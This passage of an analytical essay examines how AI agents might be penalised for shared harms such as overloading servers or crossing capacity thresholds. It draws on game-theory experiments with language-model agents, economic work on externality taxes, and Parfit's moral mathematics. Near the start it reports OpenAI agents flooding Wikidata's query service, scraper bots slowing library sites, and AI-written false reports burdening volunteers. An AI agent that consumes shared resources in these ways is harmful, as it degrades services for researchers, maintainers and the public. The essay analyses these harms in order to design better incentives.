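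These figures measure load and cost, not delay. They also show how average damage could rise without congestion. If a bot's request costs more than a person's at every level of traffic, the average cost per request rises as bots' share of traffic grows, even if no request slows another. Someone who plotted total cost against the number of requests could mistake this for a convex damage curve.

A May 2026 outage of Wikidata's public query service comes closer to measuring damage. Researchers and developers use the service to search Wikidata, a free database of facts that supports Wikipedia. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that during the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. OpenAI's agents had sent the service hundreds of thousands of queries. Wikimedia says only that heavy traffic from these agents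 may have contributed, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026).

During an incident on the same service, Wikimedia's engineers blocked requests that matched a scraper's signatures, and timeouts fell back to their usual rate, according to a ticket on their task tracker (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026). Comparing the service with and without a group of m requests measures the group's total effect, D(N) − D(N−m), but not how much one more request would have added. The same drop could follow from a smooth convex curve or from a hard limit on capacity.

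Slow service doesn't prove that AI agents are responsible. When the Wikidata Query Service fell behind on 10 November 2025, the engineers' usual tools showed no blatantly abusive traffic at first, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025). The larger of that day's two spikes lasted more than two hours.

Maimann (2026) reports in *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* that scraping bots are also slowing or crashing library sites meant for students, researchers and the public. This damage is real, but we can infer little from a crash about how much each additional bot contributed beforehand.

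### AI-assisted work and people's time

People's attention can become congested too. Volunteers who maintain free software have to check reports of bugs and security holes, and an AI tool can write a convincing report in minutes. Suppose a team can check ten reports a day. If it receives nine, the only harm from one more false report is the time spent checking it. If it receives 11, the backlog grows by one a day, and after 100 days a new report waits ten days to be checked.

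With a backlog like that, a single false report sent on the first day delays every later report by a tenth of a day. Over 100 days, about 1,100 reports arrive after it, so it adds about 110 days of waiting in total, some of it for reports of real security holes. Maintainers could measure the load by counting reports, but to show that the damage per report rises, they would have to record how long genuine reports waited as the number of reports grew.

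Submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have also risen sharply. In November 2026, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions for the 2027 edition, while the two previous editions drew about 800 each. The program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The count doesn't show how many of the extra papers came from AI, or how much harm they did. If every paper takes the same amount of reviewing, doubling the number of papers doubles the work. If delay followed the road formula and the number of reviewers stayed the same, total delay would be about 32 times as large.

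Reviewers also work to a deadline, so overload might lead to hastier reviews instead of later ones. More frequent disagreement between reviewers of the same paper than in earlier years could be a sign of this, but the cause would be hard to isolate, because the 2027 edition also introduced a limit of five submissions per author and a required video in which an author explains the work.

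## Thresholds and tipping points

A queue usually lengthens before it becomes unbearable, so people can see congestion coming. Other systems show no damage until one more user breaks them, as the 60th assistant does on the step curve.

| Assistants on the site | 59 | 60 | 61 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average share | 0 | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1 |
| Marginal effect | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
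| Sum of penalties | 0 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty of zero is correct at 59 assistants, because nothing has gone wrong, but not at 61, because the site has crashed. The overcount at the threshold grows with the number of agents needed to reach it. If the site crashed at 1,000 assistants instead, the penalties at that point would sum to 1,000 times the damage.

Marginal penalties work much better with many small thresholds at different levels than with one large threshold, because the small steps can add up to a straight line. Suppose the assistants visit 100 small sites, and the weakest crashes with one visitor, the next with two, and so on up to 100. If each crash counts as 1 unit of damage, n assistants visiting every site cause n units. Each assistant's marginal effect is then 1, and the penalties add up to the total damage.

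### A thousand agents near a threshold

An agent rarely knows exactly how many others will act. Suppose each of 1,000 agents acts with probability one half, independently of the rest, and harm of 1,000 follows if at least 500 act. An agent that acts makes a difference only if exactly 499 of the other 999 also act. The chance of this is the number of ways to pick 499 agents from 999, divided by the number of possible patterns of acting and not acting:

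999! / (499! × 500!) ÷ 2⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0252

The expected marginal effect is 1,000 times this, or about 25. The harm happens 51% of the time, so the expected harm is about 513, or about 1 for each of the 500 agents that act on average. The expected penalties therefore add up to about 25 times the expected harm.

This overcount disappears quickly if the agents become more likely to act.

| Chance that each agent acts | 40% | 48% | 50% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
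|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | near 0 | 11% | 51% | 90% | 99.9% | near 100% |
| Expected harm per acting agent | near 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Expected marginal effect | near 0 | 11.8 | 25.2 | 10.9 | 0.15 | near 0 |

At 60%, about 600 agents act, and the number is rarely more than 50 above or below that. The chance that exactly 499 others act is so small that the expected marginal effect is about 0.00000003. The effect is also practically zero at 40%, but in that case the agents actually do no harm.

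A designer who tests only small changes could conclude that restraint is useless, because lowering each agent's chance of acting from 60% to 59% prevents almost no harm. A reduction to 45% prevents nearly all of it, with 150 fewer agents acting on average.

### When all the copies choose alike

Now suppose the 1,000 agents are copies that react to the same information in the same way, so that one coin toss in effect decides for all of them. On average 500 still act, but either all of them do or none does. The expected harm is 500, almost the same as before, but the marginal effect falls from 25 to zero because whenever one copy acts, the other 999 do too. The shared choice changes the harm by 1,000, or 1 per copy, and a penalty based on removing a single copy includes none of that.

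Acting alike can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether average demand is below or above the threshold.

| Chance that each agent acts | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if agents choose independently | near 0 | 513 | near 1,000 |
| Expected harm if all choose alike | 400 | 500 | 600 |

When each agent has a 40% chance of using the resource, independent agents almost never reach 500, but copies that act together reach it two times in five. At 60%, acting together helps, because the copies all stay away two times in five, while independent agents almost always reach 500. Designers usually try to keep average demand below capacity, and in that range correlation makes overload more likely.

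Even a weak correlation matters in a large group. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance of the number of agents acting, which measures how widely that number swings around its average:

variance = N·p·(1−p)·[1 + (N−1)·ρ]

Here p is the chance that each agent acts, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, from 0 for independent choices to 1 for identical ones. With 1,000 agents and p at 40%, a correlation of just 0.01 makes the variance in the number of agents that act 11 times as large, which raises the standard deviation from about 15 agents to 51. If that number roughly follows a bell curve, the chance that at least 500 agents act rises from about one in ten billion to between 2 and 3 percent.

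### Seven small models and a limited resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied overload in groups of seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to request a shared resource, such as a charging point. The resource could serve between one and six agents at a time. The agents ran on six small, old language models (one of them used twice) with 124 to 410 million parameters. Johnson chose models of this size because they can run on a device without an internet connection.

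In each round, every model read a list of recent request counts and predicted the next one. A separate program turned the prediction into f, the chance that demand would stay within capacity. Each agent also had a disposition d between 0 and 1, which determined how far it followed the forecast or did the opposite:

chance of requesting = d·f + (1−d)·(1−f)

If demand stayed within capacity, the agents that made requests gained a point and the others lost one. In an overload, the agents that held back gained the point. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

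| Level | How the agents chose |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin tosses, with the odds set to capacity divided by the number of agents |
| 2 | Identical models whose dispositions adapted to results |
| 3 | Different models that always followed their forecasts |
| 4 | Different models whose dispositions adapted |
| 5 | As level 4, but agents also formed groups with others of similar disposition |

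Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 and ran the other three for 500 rounds, 20 times at each capacity. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, the coin tosses caused the fewest overloads and the identical adapting models caused the most. When it could serve more than about 60% of them, levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded it. The curves for all five levels crossed near a capacity-to-population ratio of one half, and the crossover was similar for groups of 11 and 15 agents.

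Johnson attributes the difference between levels 4 and 5 to the size of the groups that act together. At level 5, the seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent acting alone. A group of three adds three requests at once, so it contributes 3² = 9 to a rough measure of how widely demand swings. The total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, compared with 49 if all seven move together. With 15 agents, forming groups reduced the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40 but raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

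These blocs would also make marginal penalties erratic. If the resource can serve two agents and one bloc of three requests it, each of the three is decisive, so their penalties add up to three times the harm. If the lone agent joins them, no single agent is decisive and all four penalties are zero.

The crossover at one half may come more from the experiment's design than from the agents' sophistication. The starting dispositions were evenly spread from 0 to 1, so their average was one half. If the models agree on f, the formula above implies that the average chance of making a request is also one half, whatever f is. Seven agents tossing fair coins would overload a resource in 77% of rounds if it serves two agents, but in only 6% if it serves five. For Level 1, which matches the odds of requesting to capacity, the rates are 32% and 36%. The overload rates for these two kinds of coin toss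 also cross at a ratio of one half, without language models, learning or groups. If the agents were more inclined to make requests, the crossover would probably be somewhere else.

Johnson recommends identical, cheap software for a city with seven electric cars and two charging points. That advice depends on each car choosing at random, independently of the others, with odds that someone has matched to the number of charging points. Identical cars that learned from results would be at level 2, the worst of the five. The study also finds that some agents profit from scarcity, but their high scores did not mean that they got the resource. With capacity for only one agent, the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents that tended to follow their forecasts won 84.2% of the time at level 5, so most of their wins must have come from holding back.

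### Larger models at the El Farol bar

In the El Farol problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur posed in 1994, a bar is worth visiting only if it isn't too full. Mori and Johnson used the problem to test larger models in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. In each round, three or four agents chose whether to go. The scoring was the same as in Johnson's study, but these agents knew both the bar's capacity and the number of players.

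When four agents each chose whether to go to a bar with room for two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overfilled it in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by an independent coin toss, the bar would have been overfilled in 31.25% of rounds. All of these models are now well behind the most capable ones.

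Correlated choices can't be the whole explanation. Overfilling this bar takes at least three agents, so an overfill rate of 72.5% means that at least 2.2 agents went on average. The larger models therefore went too often, and perhaps also at the same times. The agents' instructions could account for some of this, since each was supposed to maximise its own score. If four independent agents settled on odds of going that none could improve on alone, each would go about 65% of the time, and they would overfill the bar in 57% of rounds. The smaller models overfilled it about that often.

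Mori and Johnson also varied the agents' personalities, which mattered more than model size. In groups of three larger models with room for one, cautious agents overfilled the bar in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. Within each group, the agents' choices were only weakly correlated from round to round. Three independent agents that each went 80% of the time would overfill the bar in 90% of rounds, so a shared tendency to go is enough to explain the optimists' result, even if they didn't change their choices in unison.

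Mori and Johnson acknowledge that differences in personality and other settings may have affected the comparison between larger and smaller models. The main comparison also used a capacity-to-population ratio of one half, where Johnson found little difference between levels of sophistication. Both studies found that more capable agents don't necessarily share a limited resource better, but neither isolates the effect of capability.

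### People facing a known or uncertain threshold

The capacity was fixed in these games, but people often don't know where a threshold lies, and this can affect how much they will do to avoid crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer than 150 of the 200 possible chips, every member lost €15. The harmful act in this game is leaving a chip unbought, and the damage occurs when the group leaves more than 50 unbought. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

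When the threshold was 150 chips and everyone knew it, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. The other two each failed because one person bought far less than pledged. When the students knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed, with groups proposing an average of 166 chips but buying only 77. Across the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 were certain to suffer the loss and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it.

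In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg asked how much uncertainty it takes to cause this collapse. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range w chips wide, and the group's total is already inside that range. One more chip then lowers the chance of the loss by 1/w, which is worth €15/w to the person who buys it. An expensive chip costs €1 and pays its buyer €0.05 back, so it is worth buying for selfish reasons only if

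15/w ≥ 0.95, or w ≤ 15.8

They tested ranges on both sides of this line, again with ten groups of ten.

| Threshold | Expected loss one chip saves its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if the chip is decisive | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
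| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 condition each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same sessions and don't count as a replication.

The expected saving in the table is a marginal effect, but it includes only the buyer's own loss, whereas an impact penalty would count everyone's. With a threshold between 100 and 200, one more chip costs €1, saves the ten members a total of €1.50 in expected losses and pays them €0.50. A student charged for the whole group's losses would therefore have a reason to buy it. The charge would have no effect while the group's total was below 100, but the cheap chips alone can bring it to 100, and each of those costs €0.10 and pays the group €0.50. Uncertainty about the threshold weakened selfish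 restraint in the experiment, but it would make a marginal penalty work better, because each chip between 100 and 200 would reduce the expected loss, whereas with a known threshold only the chip that reaches it does.

Later experiments gave more mixed results. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a similar game over ten rounds. Halfway through, some groups were given a narrower range for the threshold. Narrowing it to within 10% of the expected value increased cooperation, though not reliably, and narrowing it to within 30% did not help. Their larger study of 750 people, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, found that uncertainty lowered contributions when the average threshold required three quarters of the players'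 money, but not when it required half. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, uncertainty was most harmful when players also didn't know the odds. AI agents may not behave like these players, but the calculation of what one more chip is worth would be the same.

### Damage that outlasts the agents

The damage curve D(n) assumes that harm depends on how many agents are acting now, but some harm remains after they leave. If the crash leaves the volunteer so fed up that they close the bird site for good, the damage is still 100 the next evening, even if only ten assistants try to visit. The damage then depends on the largest number of assistants that ever visited at once, and no assistant can reduce it by staying away.

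Recovery can have its own threshold. Suppose the site crashes at 60 assistants and can restart only when fewer than 20 are trying to connect. If 40 keep trying, the site stays down, even though 40 would not have crashed it. At least 21 would have to leave before it could restart, so the marginal effect of any one assistant staying is zero.

A penalty on irreversible harm therefore has to act before the harm happens. Barrett and Dannenberg mention space debris, which could make an important orbit unusable once enough accumulates. Suppose losing the orbit counts as a harm of 1,000, and the critical number of pieces is equally likely to be any number from 101 to 200. The 101st piece has a one in 100 chance of being critical, so its expected harm is 10. If 150 pieces are in orbit and nothing has happened, only 50 possible values remain, and the expected harm of the next piece is 20. For the 191st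 piece it is 100. The penalty should rise with every piece that turns out to be safe, even though a long record without accidents might seem reassuring. Once the orbit is unusable, the penalty for this harm drops to zero.

The designer may also lack the measurements to do this. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that nobody can count a fish stock directly, and catches may stay high until just before a collapse because some species gather more closely together. A penalty that relied on falling catches would then come too late.

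### Imagined partners

Researchers who train teams of robots have a similar problem with tasks that need several robots at once. They often use difference rewards, which compare the team's result with and without a given robot. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same comparison to teams of language models, except for the agent that writes the final answer, because removing that agent would leave no answer to score.

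In *The Power of Suggestion*, Zerbel and Tumer describe a large table that takes at least three robots to move. A robot that tries to lift it alone is doing the right thing, but the table stays where it is with or without that robot, so the robot's difference reward is zero. It learns nothing from the attempt unless two others try at the same time.

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, deal with this by adding imaginary copies of the robot:

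D++ = [G(with n extra copies of the agent) − G(actual)] / n

where G is the team's score. If moving the table is worth 12 points and one robot is lifting, one imagined partner changes nothing, but two would succeed, so the robot gets 12/2 = 6. If two robots are already lifting, each needs only one imagined partner and gets 12. Once three are lifting, extra copies add nothing and D++ is zero, but the ordinary difference reward is now 12. The method therefore calculates both and uses the higher one.

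Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested this with 12 simulated robots exploring an area with ten points of interest. A point counted only if at least three robots observed it together in one test, and at least six in another. D++ did better than both the difference reward and the team's score alone. Tasks of this kind are still used as a benchmark, for example in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026). They get harder as the required number of robots rises.

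On the bird site, D++ would penalize assistants before the crash. With 20 assistants on the site, it takes 40 imagined copies to reach the threshold of 60, so each real assistant's penalty is 100/40 = 2.5. With 40 assistants the penalty is 5, and with 59 it is 100. The penalty grows with each added assistant, whereas the ordinary marginal effect stays at zero until the 60th arrives.

However, the 20 assistants would receive penalties totaling 50 despite doing no damage. Rewarding a robot that lifts the table too early does little harm, because the designer wants more robots to come and help, but penalizing assistants too early discourages useful visits that might never have caused a crash. Unlike an expected marginal effect, D++ also does not account for how likely the imagined copies are to turn up. The early penalty makes more sense if the missing 40 are copies of the same model and their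 users are all watching the same television programme.

Imagining identical copies of an agent can also miss harm that requires different abilities. One agent might be able to read a clinic's records while another can send emails to strangers, and a leak needs both. Any number of copies of the first agent would leak nothing. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer addressed this problem for robots of different types in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* by having each robot learn which types of partner to imagine. This outperformed choosing partners at random by more than 40%. A designer looking for joint harms would also need to imagine agents with other tools and permissions.

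Adding copies doesn't help once the site has crashed. With 100 assistants, the damage stays at 100 whether the designer imagines adding more or removing one, so both penalties are zero. Zerbel and Tumer note that setting n to −1 in the D++ formula gives the ordinary difference reward. Setting n to −41 removes enough assistants to prevent the crash, and gives each of the 100 assistants a penalty of 100/41, or about 2.4. These penalties sum to about 244, more than twice the damage.

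## When a miscount leads to too little or too much restraint

A penalty can divide up harm that has already happened, or it can steer agents away from acts that do more harm than good. A volunteer who sends out bills for a crashed website is dividing up harm, and wants the charges to add up to the damage. A company that trains assistants cares instead about how many of them visit the site, which depends on how each assistant's penalty compares with what its visit is worth.

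In simple cases, penalties can total twice the damage without holding back too many agents (over-restraint), or total half of it without holding back too few (under-restraint). Comparing the total penalty with the damage is therefore not enough to tell whether the penalties restrain too many agents or too few.

### An overcount that restrains the right number

Suppose the damage on the bird site is n²/100, there are 100 assistants, and each visit is worth 1.2 to the assistant's user. An assistant visits if this gain exceeds its penalty. For everyone together, gains minus damage come to

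1.2n − n²/100 = 36 − (n − 60)²/100

so the best number of visitors is 60.

| Assistants visiting | 40 | 60 | 61 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gains | 48 | 72 | 73.2 | 120 |
| Damage | 16 | 36 | 37.2 | 100 |
| Gains minus damage | 32 | 36 | 35.99 | 20 |
| Marginal effect | 0.79 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.99 |
| Average share | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

An assistant visits the site if 59 others are there, because its marginal penalty is 1.19, but stays away if 60 others are there, because the penalty is then 1.21. The group therefore has an equilibrium at 60 visitors, where no assistant gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The penalties on the 60 visitors total about 71, almost double the harm of 36, but exactly the right number of assistants visit.

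When each assistant's penalty is an average share of the damage, the penalties always add up to the total damage, but all 100 assistants still visit the site because each gains 1.2 and is penalized only 1. The 100th visitor adds 1.99 of damage and is penalized for only 1 of it. The other 0.99 falls on the 99 assistants already there, whose penalties each rise by 0.01. With all 100 on the site, total gains minus total damage is 20, down from 36.

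When some visits are worth more than others, average shares also let in visits that are worth less than the damage they add. Suppose 50 users value a visit at 2 and the other 50 value it at 0.9. The net gain is highest, at 75, when only the first 50 visit. Marginal penalties produce this outcome because a 51st visitor would face a penalty of 1.01, which is more than the 0.9 the visit is worth. Under average shares, 40 of the less interested users also send their assistants, and the net gain falls to 55.

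The most extreme overcount in the earlier examples was on the step curve, where the penalties for 60 assistants total 6,000 for damage of 100. With gains of 1.2, that total would never arise, because an assistant that finds 59 others on the site faces a penalty of 100 and stays away. This is the best outcome available. But the step curve has another equilibrium, in which all 100 assistants are already on the site and it is down. Each then has a penalty of zero and no reason to leave.

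### An undercount with two stable outcomes

The square-root curve, 10√n, has the same problem, even though it has no sudden crash. Suppose each assistant that repeats the location of a rare bird's nest gives its user a benefit worth 0.8.

| Assistants repeating it | 0 | 1 | 39 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gains | 0 | 0.8 | 31.2 | 80 | 160 |
| Damage | 0 | 10 | 62.4 | 100 | 141.4 |
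| Gains minus damage | 0 | −9.2 | −31.2 | −20 | 18.6 |
| Marginal effect | – | 10 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Average share | – | 10 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

In a group of 100, the best outcome is for nobody to repeat the location. If nobody does, a marginal penalty keeps it that way, because the first assistant to repeat it would face a penalty of 10 for a gain of 0.8. But if all 100 are already repeating it, each faces a penalty of only 0.50 and continues, for a combined net loss of 20. The tipping point is about 39 assistants. Below it, assistants stop until none are repeating the location, and above it, more join until all 100 are.

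An undercount therefore doesn't always lead to too little restraint. The same formula can produce perfect restraint or none, depending on how many agents are acting at the start. It can also produce too much. In a group of 200, gains exceed damage by 18.6 if everyone acts, but if no one is acting at the start, no one ever does, because the first agent to act would still face a penalty of 10.

Charging each assistant its average share of the damage would end the harm in the group of 100, provided the rule applies to all of them. Each share is at least 1 however many assistants are acting, so they all stop. Suppose instead that a company's penalty applies to only one assistant, and the 99 others will repeat the location whatever it does. If the regulated assistant speaks, its user gains 0.8 and the damage rises by 0.50. Its average share of 1 exceeds its user's gain, so it keeps quiet, and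 the world is worse off by 0.30.

A penalty based on average shares would help only if it covered nearly every assistant. If m of the 100 assistants are regulated and all of them stop, they prevent damage of 100 − 10√(100 − m) and give up gains of 0.8m. The prevented damage is larger only when m is at least 94. With 93 regulated assistants, stopping them all prevents damage of 73.5 but gives up gains of 74.4, because the remaining seven still do more than a quarter of the original damage.

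### Several local optima

Economists know this as a failure of the conditions that make the best outcome easy to find. If damage is convex and every agent gains the same amount, a graph of gains minus damage has one peak, and small improvements lead to it from either side. With damage of 10√n, the graph dips in the middle and has a local peak at each end. Baumol and Oates (2012), in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, a chapter first printed in 1988, argue that harmful side effects can create many peaks if they are strong enough. Taxes can move an economy towards one peak or another but can't change the shape of the graph, and Baumol and Oates warn that prices may lead away from the best outcome. Murty (2010) likewise finds that an equilibrium under a pollution tax may be inefficient in these conditions.

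*How to Fix a Coordination Failure* (Sturm, 2023) describes a small economy with the same two-ended shape, but with benefits in place of harm. Two households each choose between traditional work and industry, and industrial workers become more productive when there are more of them. Suppose a traditional worker produces 1.5, a lone industrial worker 1, and each of two industrial workers 2. Total output is then 3 if both stay in traditional work, 2.5 if one moves, and 4 if both do. The outputs of 3 and 4 are both local peaks, and Sturm quotes Pigou's remark about such peaks that "only one of them is the highest hill-top of all". A subsidy equal to the marginal benefit of moving can support the output of 4, but it can also leave both households in traditional work, since neither gains by moving alone.

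Random behaviour might help a group escape from a bad equilibrium. Sturm reports William Sandholm's result that if people adjust their choices short-sightedly and with a little noise, marginal taxes lead in the long run to the best outcome nearly all the time. However, this could take a very long time. In the group of 100 assistants, about 61 would have to stop at once to get past the tipping point. If each independently stopped by mistake on 1% of days, the chance of that many stopping on any given day would be about one in 10⁹⁴.

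The effect of noise also depends on how likely each mistake is. Going from no assistants to 100 takes only about 40 simultaneous mistakes, so if mistakes were equally likely in both states, the group would spend more time in the harmful one. Noise favours the better outcome here only if mistakes that bring larger losses are rarer than those that bring smaller ones. Under the marginal penalty, an assistant that breaks a silence loses 9.2, while one that falls silent among 99 others loses 0.3.

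### Parfit's rescue missions

The regulated assistant among 99 others resembles a rescuer in an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues against the share-of-the-total view, which credits each person with an equal part of what a group achieves.

Philosophy Now retells the first of his cases. A lift can bring a hundred trapped miners to the surface if four people stand on a platform, and four are ready to do it. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. The miners will live either way, so a hundred people survive if you join and 110 survive if you leave. Yet if each rescuer is credited with an equal share of the lives saved, you should join, because your share would be 100/5 = 20 lives, more than the ten you could save elsewhere.

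Parfit's second rescue mission shows the opposite error. Only four people, including you, can help save a hundred others, and all four are needed. You could instead save fifty other people on your own. Your equal share of the hundred is 25, so on the share view you should save the fifty, and the hundred die. If you stay, you make a difference of 100 lives. The same is true of each of the other three rescuers, so the four contributions add up to 400 lives when only a hundred were in danger.

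The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* has an everyday example of that absurd-sounding total. If two judges on a panel of three vote for a debater, the debater and each of those two judges were necessary for the win, so three people each made the whole difference to one victory. The figures don't contradict each other, because each measures what would have happened without that one person, and they don't need to be added together.

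A defender of equal shares can concede Parfit's point about choices and reply that the shares were only meant for dividing a reward or penalty, not for guiding what anyone does. Four rescuers who receive a reward for saving the miners have to divide it somehow, and equal parts are reasonable. But RECON shows how easily the two uses mix, because it splits a joint penalty among robots that also plan their routes around their shares.

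Parfit's reasoning also assumes that the other people's choices are fixed. Suppose all five rescuers are alike, each could save ten people elsewhere, and each expects the other four to stay on the platform. Each calculates that leaving would save ten more lives. If all five leave, they save fifty people but the hundred miners die. Counting the difference one person makes is right for a single rescuer who knows what the others will do, but it can lead to disaster when five rescuers who reason alike choose at the same moment.

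### Harm done by a set of acts

Judging each act by its marginal effect also has a problem when harm is overdetermined. Suppose two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter made a difference, so by this test neither acted wrongly. Parfit counts this test as another mistake. An act that makes no difference may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

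It is hard to say which set of people to count. If neither shooter had fired and a passer-by had also walked a different way, the victim would have lived, yet the passer-by did nothing wrong. Parfit picks the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Here that group contains only the two shooters.

On the step curve, with 100 assistants on a crashed site, at least 41 would have to leave to prevent the crash. Any 41 would do, so there are an enormous number of possible groups of that size, and every assistant belongs to some of them. The principle can therefore explain why each visit might be wrong, but it doesn't determine how large the penalty for each visit should be.

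It also conflicts with the advice in the rescue missions if the aim is to choose the best act. Once 99 assistants are certain to repeat a nest's location, one more adds 0.50 of harm and 0.8 of benefit. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can accept that the 100 do something terrible together and still deny that the last one should stop. Someone who thinks complicity matters in itself will disagree, and the damage curve can't settle that dispute. The dispute hardly arises for a company that controls all 100 copies with one decision, because the relevant difference is the one all the copies make together.

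Another reply appeals to uncertainty. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment handles harms to large numbers of people better than Parfit's framework does. She criticizes his treatment of effects too small to notice, not his treatment of equal shares. Still, the method would give an agent a nonzero penalty whenever it might be decisive. This helps near a threshold but does little once the harm is almost certain, because the chance of being decisive is then practically zero.

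### Charges when new firms can join

So far each agent has made one choice, whether to act. The operator of a fleet of assistants also chooses how many to run and how much each of them does, much as an industry settles both the number of its factories and the output of each one. Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, ask whether a tax on each unit of output can get both right. In their model, n identical firms each produce q units, and the damage D(n, q) may depend on n and q separately. They prove four theorems:

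1. If the number of firms is fixed, some tax per unit leads to the best output.
2. If firms can freely enter and leave, there is in general no tax per unit that leads to the best outcome.
3. With free entry, a tax per unit does work if damage depends only on total output, n × q.
4. A tax per unit combined with a fixed charge or subsidy for each firm always works.

The second theorem holds because the tax raises a firm's average cost by the same amount at every level of output. The size at which a firm produces most cheaply stays the same, and competition pushes firms to that size. A higher tax reduces the number of firms but can't change their size. That is a problem if size affects damage. For example, starting up a steel furnace may cause pollution however much steel it then makes, so a few large furnaces would be cleaner than many small ones.

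The fixed charge in the fourth theorem fills the gap exactly:

fixed charge = damage from one more firm − unit tax that the firm already pays

Suppose each visit to the bird site causes 3 units of damage when the assistant connects and 1 more for every page it loads. A five-page visit then causes 8 units of damage. A tax of 1 per page collects only 5, so the assistant should also pay a fixed charge of 3 per visit. If the damage were instead the square of the number of pages, a five-page visit would cause 25 units, and a tax at the marginal rate of 10 per page would collect 50. The assistant should then get 25 back, which is the same as exempting half of its pages from the tax.

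Carlton and Loury's third theorem matters most for overcounts. Suppose the damage is x²/100, where x is the total number of pages that all the assistants load. A charge per page equal to the marginal damage, 2x/100, raises twice as much money as the damage. This doesn't discourage too many operators from entering, because a small newcomer pays only for the damage its own pages add. Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, interprets the surplus as rent for a scarce resource, like the income a landowner gets from good land.

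An overcount can cause too much restraint when the newcomer is large. Suppose assistants already load 40 pages and a company wants to load 20 more. At 60 pages the marginal charge is 1.20 per page, so the company's bill would be 24. But its pages would add only 20 in damage, raising the total from 16 to 36. If the pages are worth 22 to the company's users, the company should enter, but a bill of 24 would deter it. Spulber notes that several earlier papers found this problem with large polluters, and that the remedy is to make the total bill equal the damage the newcomer adds. A single charge for the damage added by all 20 pages together would do this.

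Spulber and the economist Robert Kohn both replied to Carlton and Loury that the problem comes from taxing the steel instead of the pollution. A tax on pollution gives small firms the right incentives to enter, choose their size and clean up, without any fixed charge. Kohn (1986), in *The Rate of Emission and the Optimal Scale of the Polluting Firm*, gives an example in which an untaxed firm makes 128 units, but emissions per unit are lowest at 100 units. The efficient firm then makes about 124 units, and about 133 firms replace the original 128 firms to keep total output the same.

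This reply does not refute the theorems. In a footnote, Kohn corrects his earlier description of the tax in Carlton and Loury's paper as a tax on emissions, saying that it is a tax on output. He also reports that official US figures mostly treat emissions as proportional to output, in which case the two taxes are equivalent. Diesel generators on ships are an exception. For several pollutants, their emissions per gallon of fuel fall and then rise as generator size increases.

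For the bird site, the equivalent of taxing pollution would be to charge for the load on the server. Connecting would then incur a larger charge than loading one more page, so no separate entry charge would be needed. Designers may have to settle for counting visits, because visits are easier to observe. Environmental policymakers usually make the same compromise, and it can lose much of the benefit. In a model by Fullerton and Hong, a tax on output achieved less than half the welfare gain of a tax on emissions.

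### Difference rewards and learning at the same time

AI researchers reached a similar result about incentives from another direction. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), studied how to reward many learning agents so that each one's success also helps the group. If G is the group's total score, the difference reward for agent i is

reward = G(everyone) − G(everyone except i)

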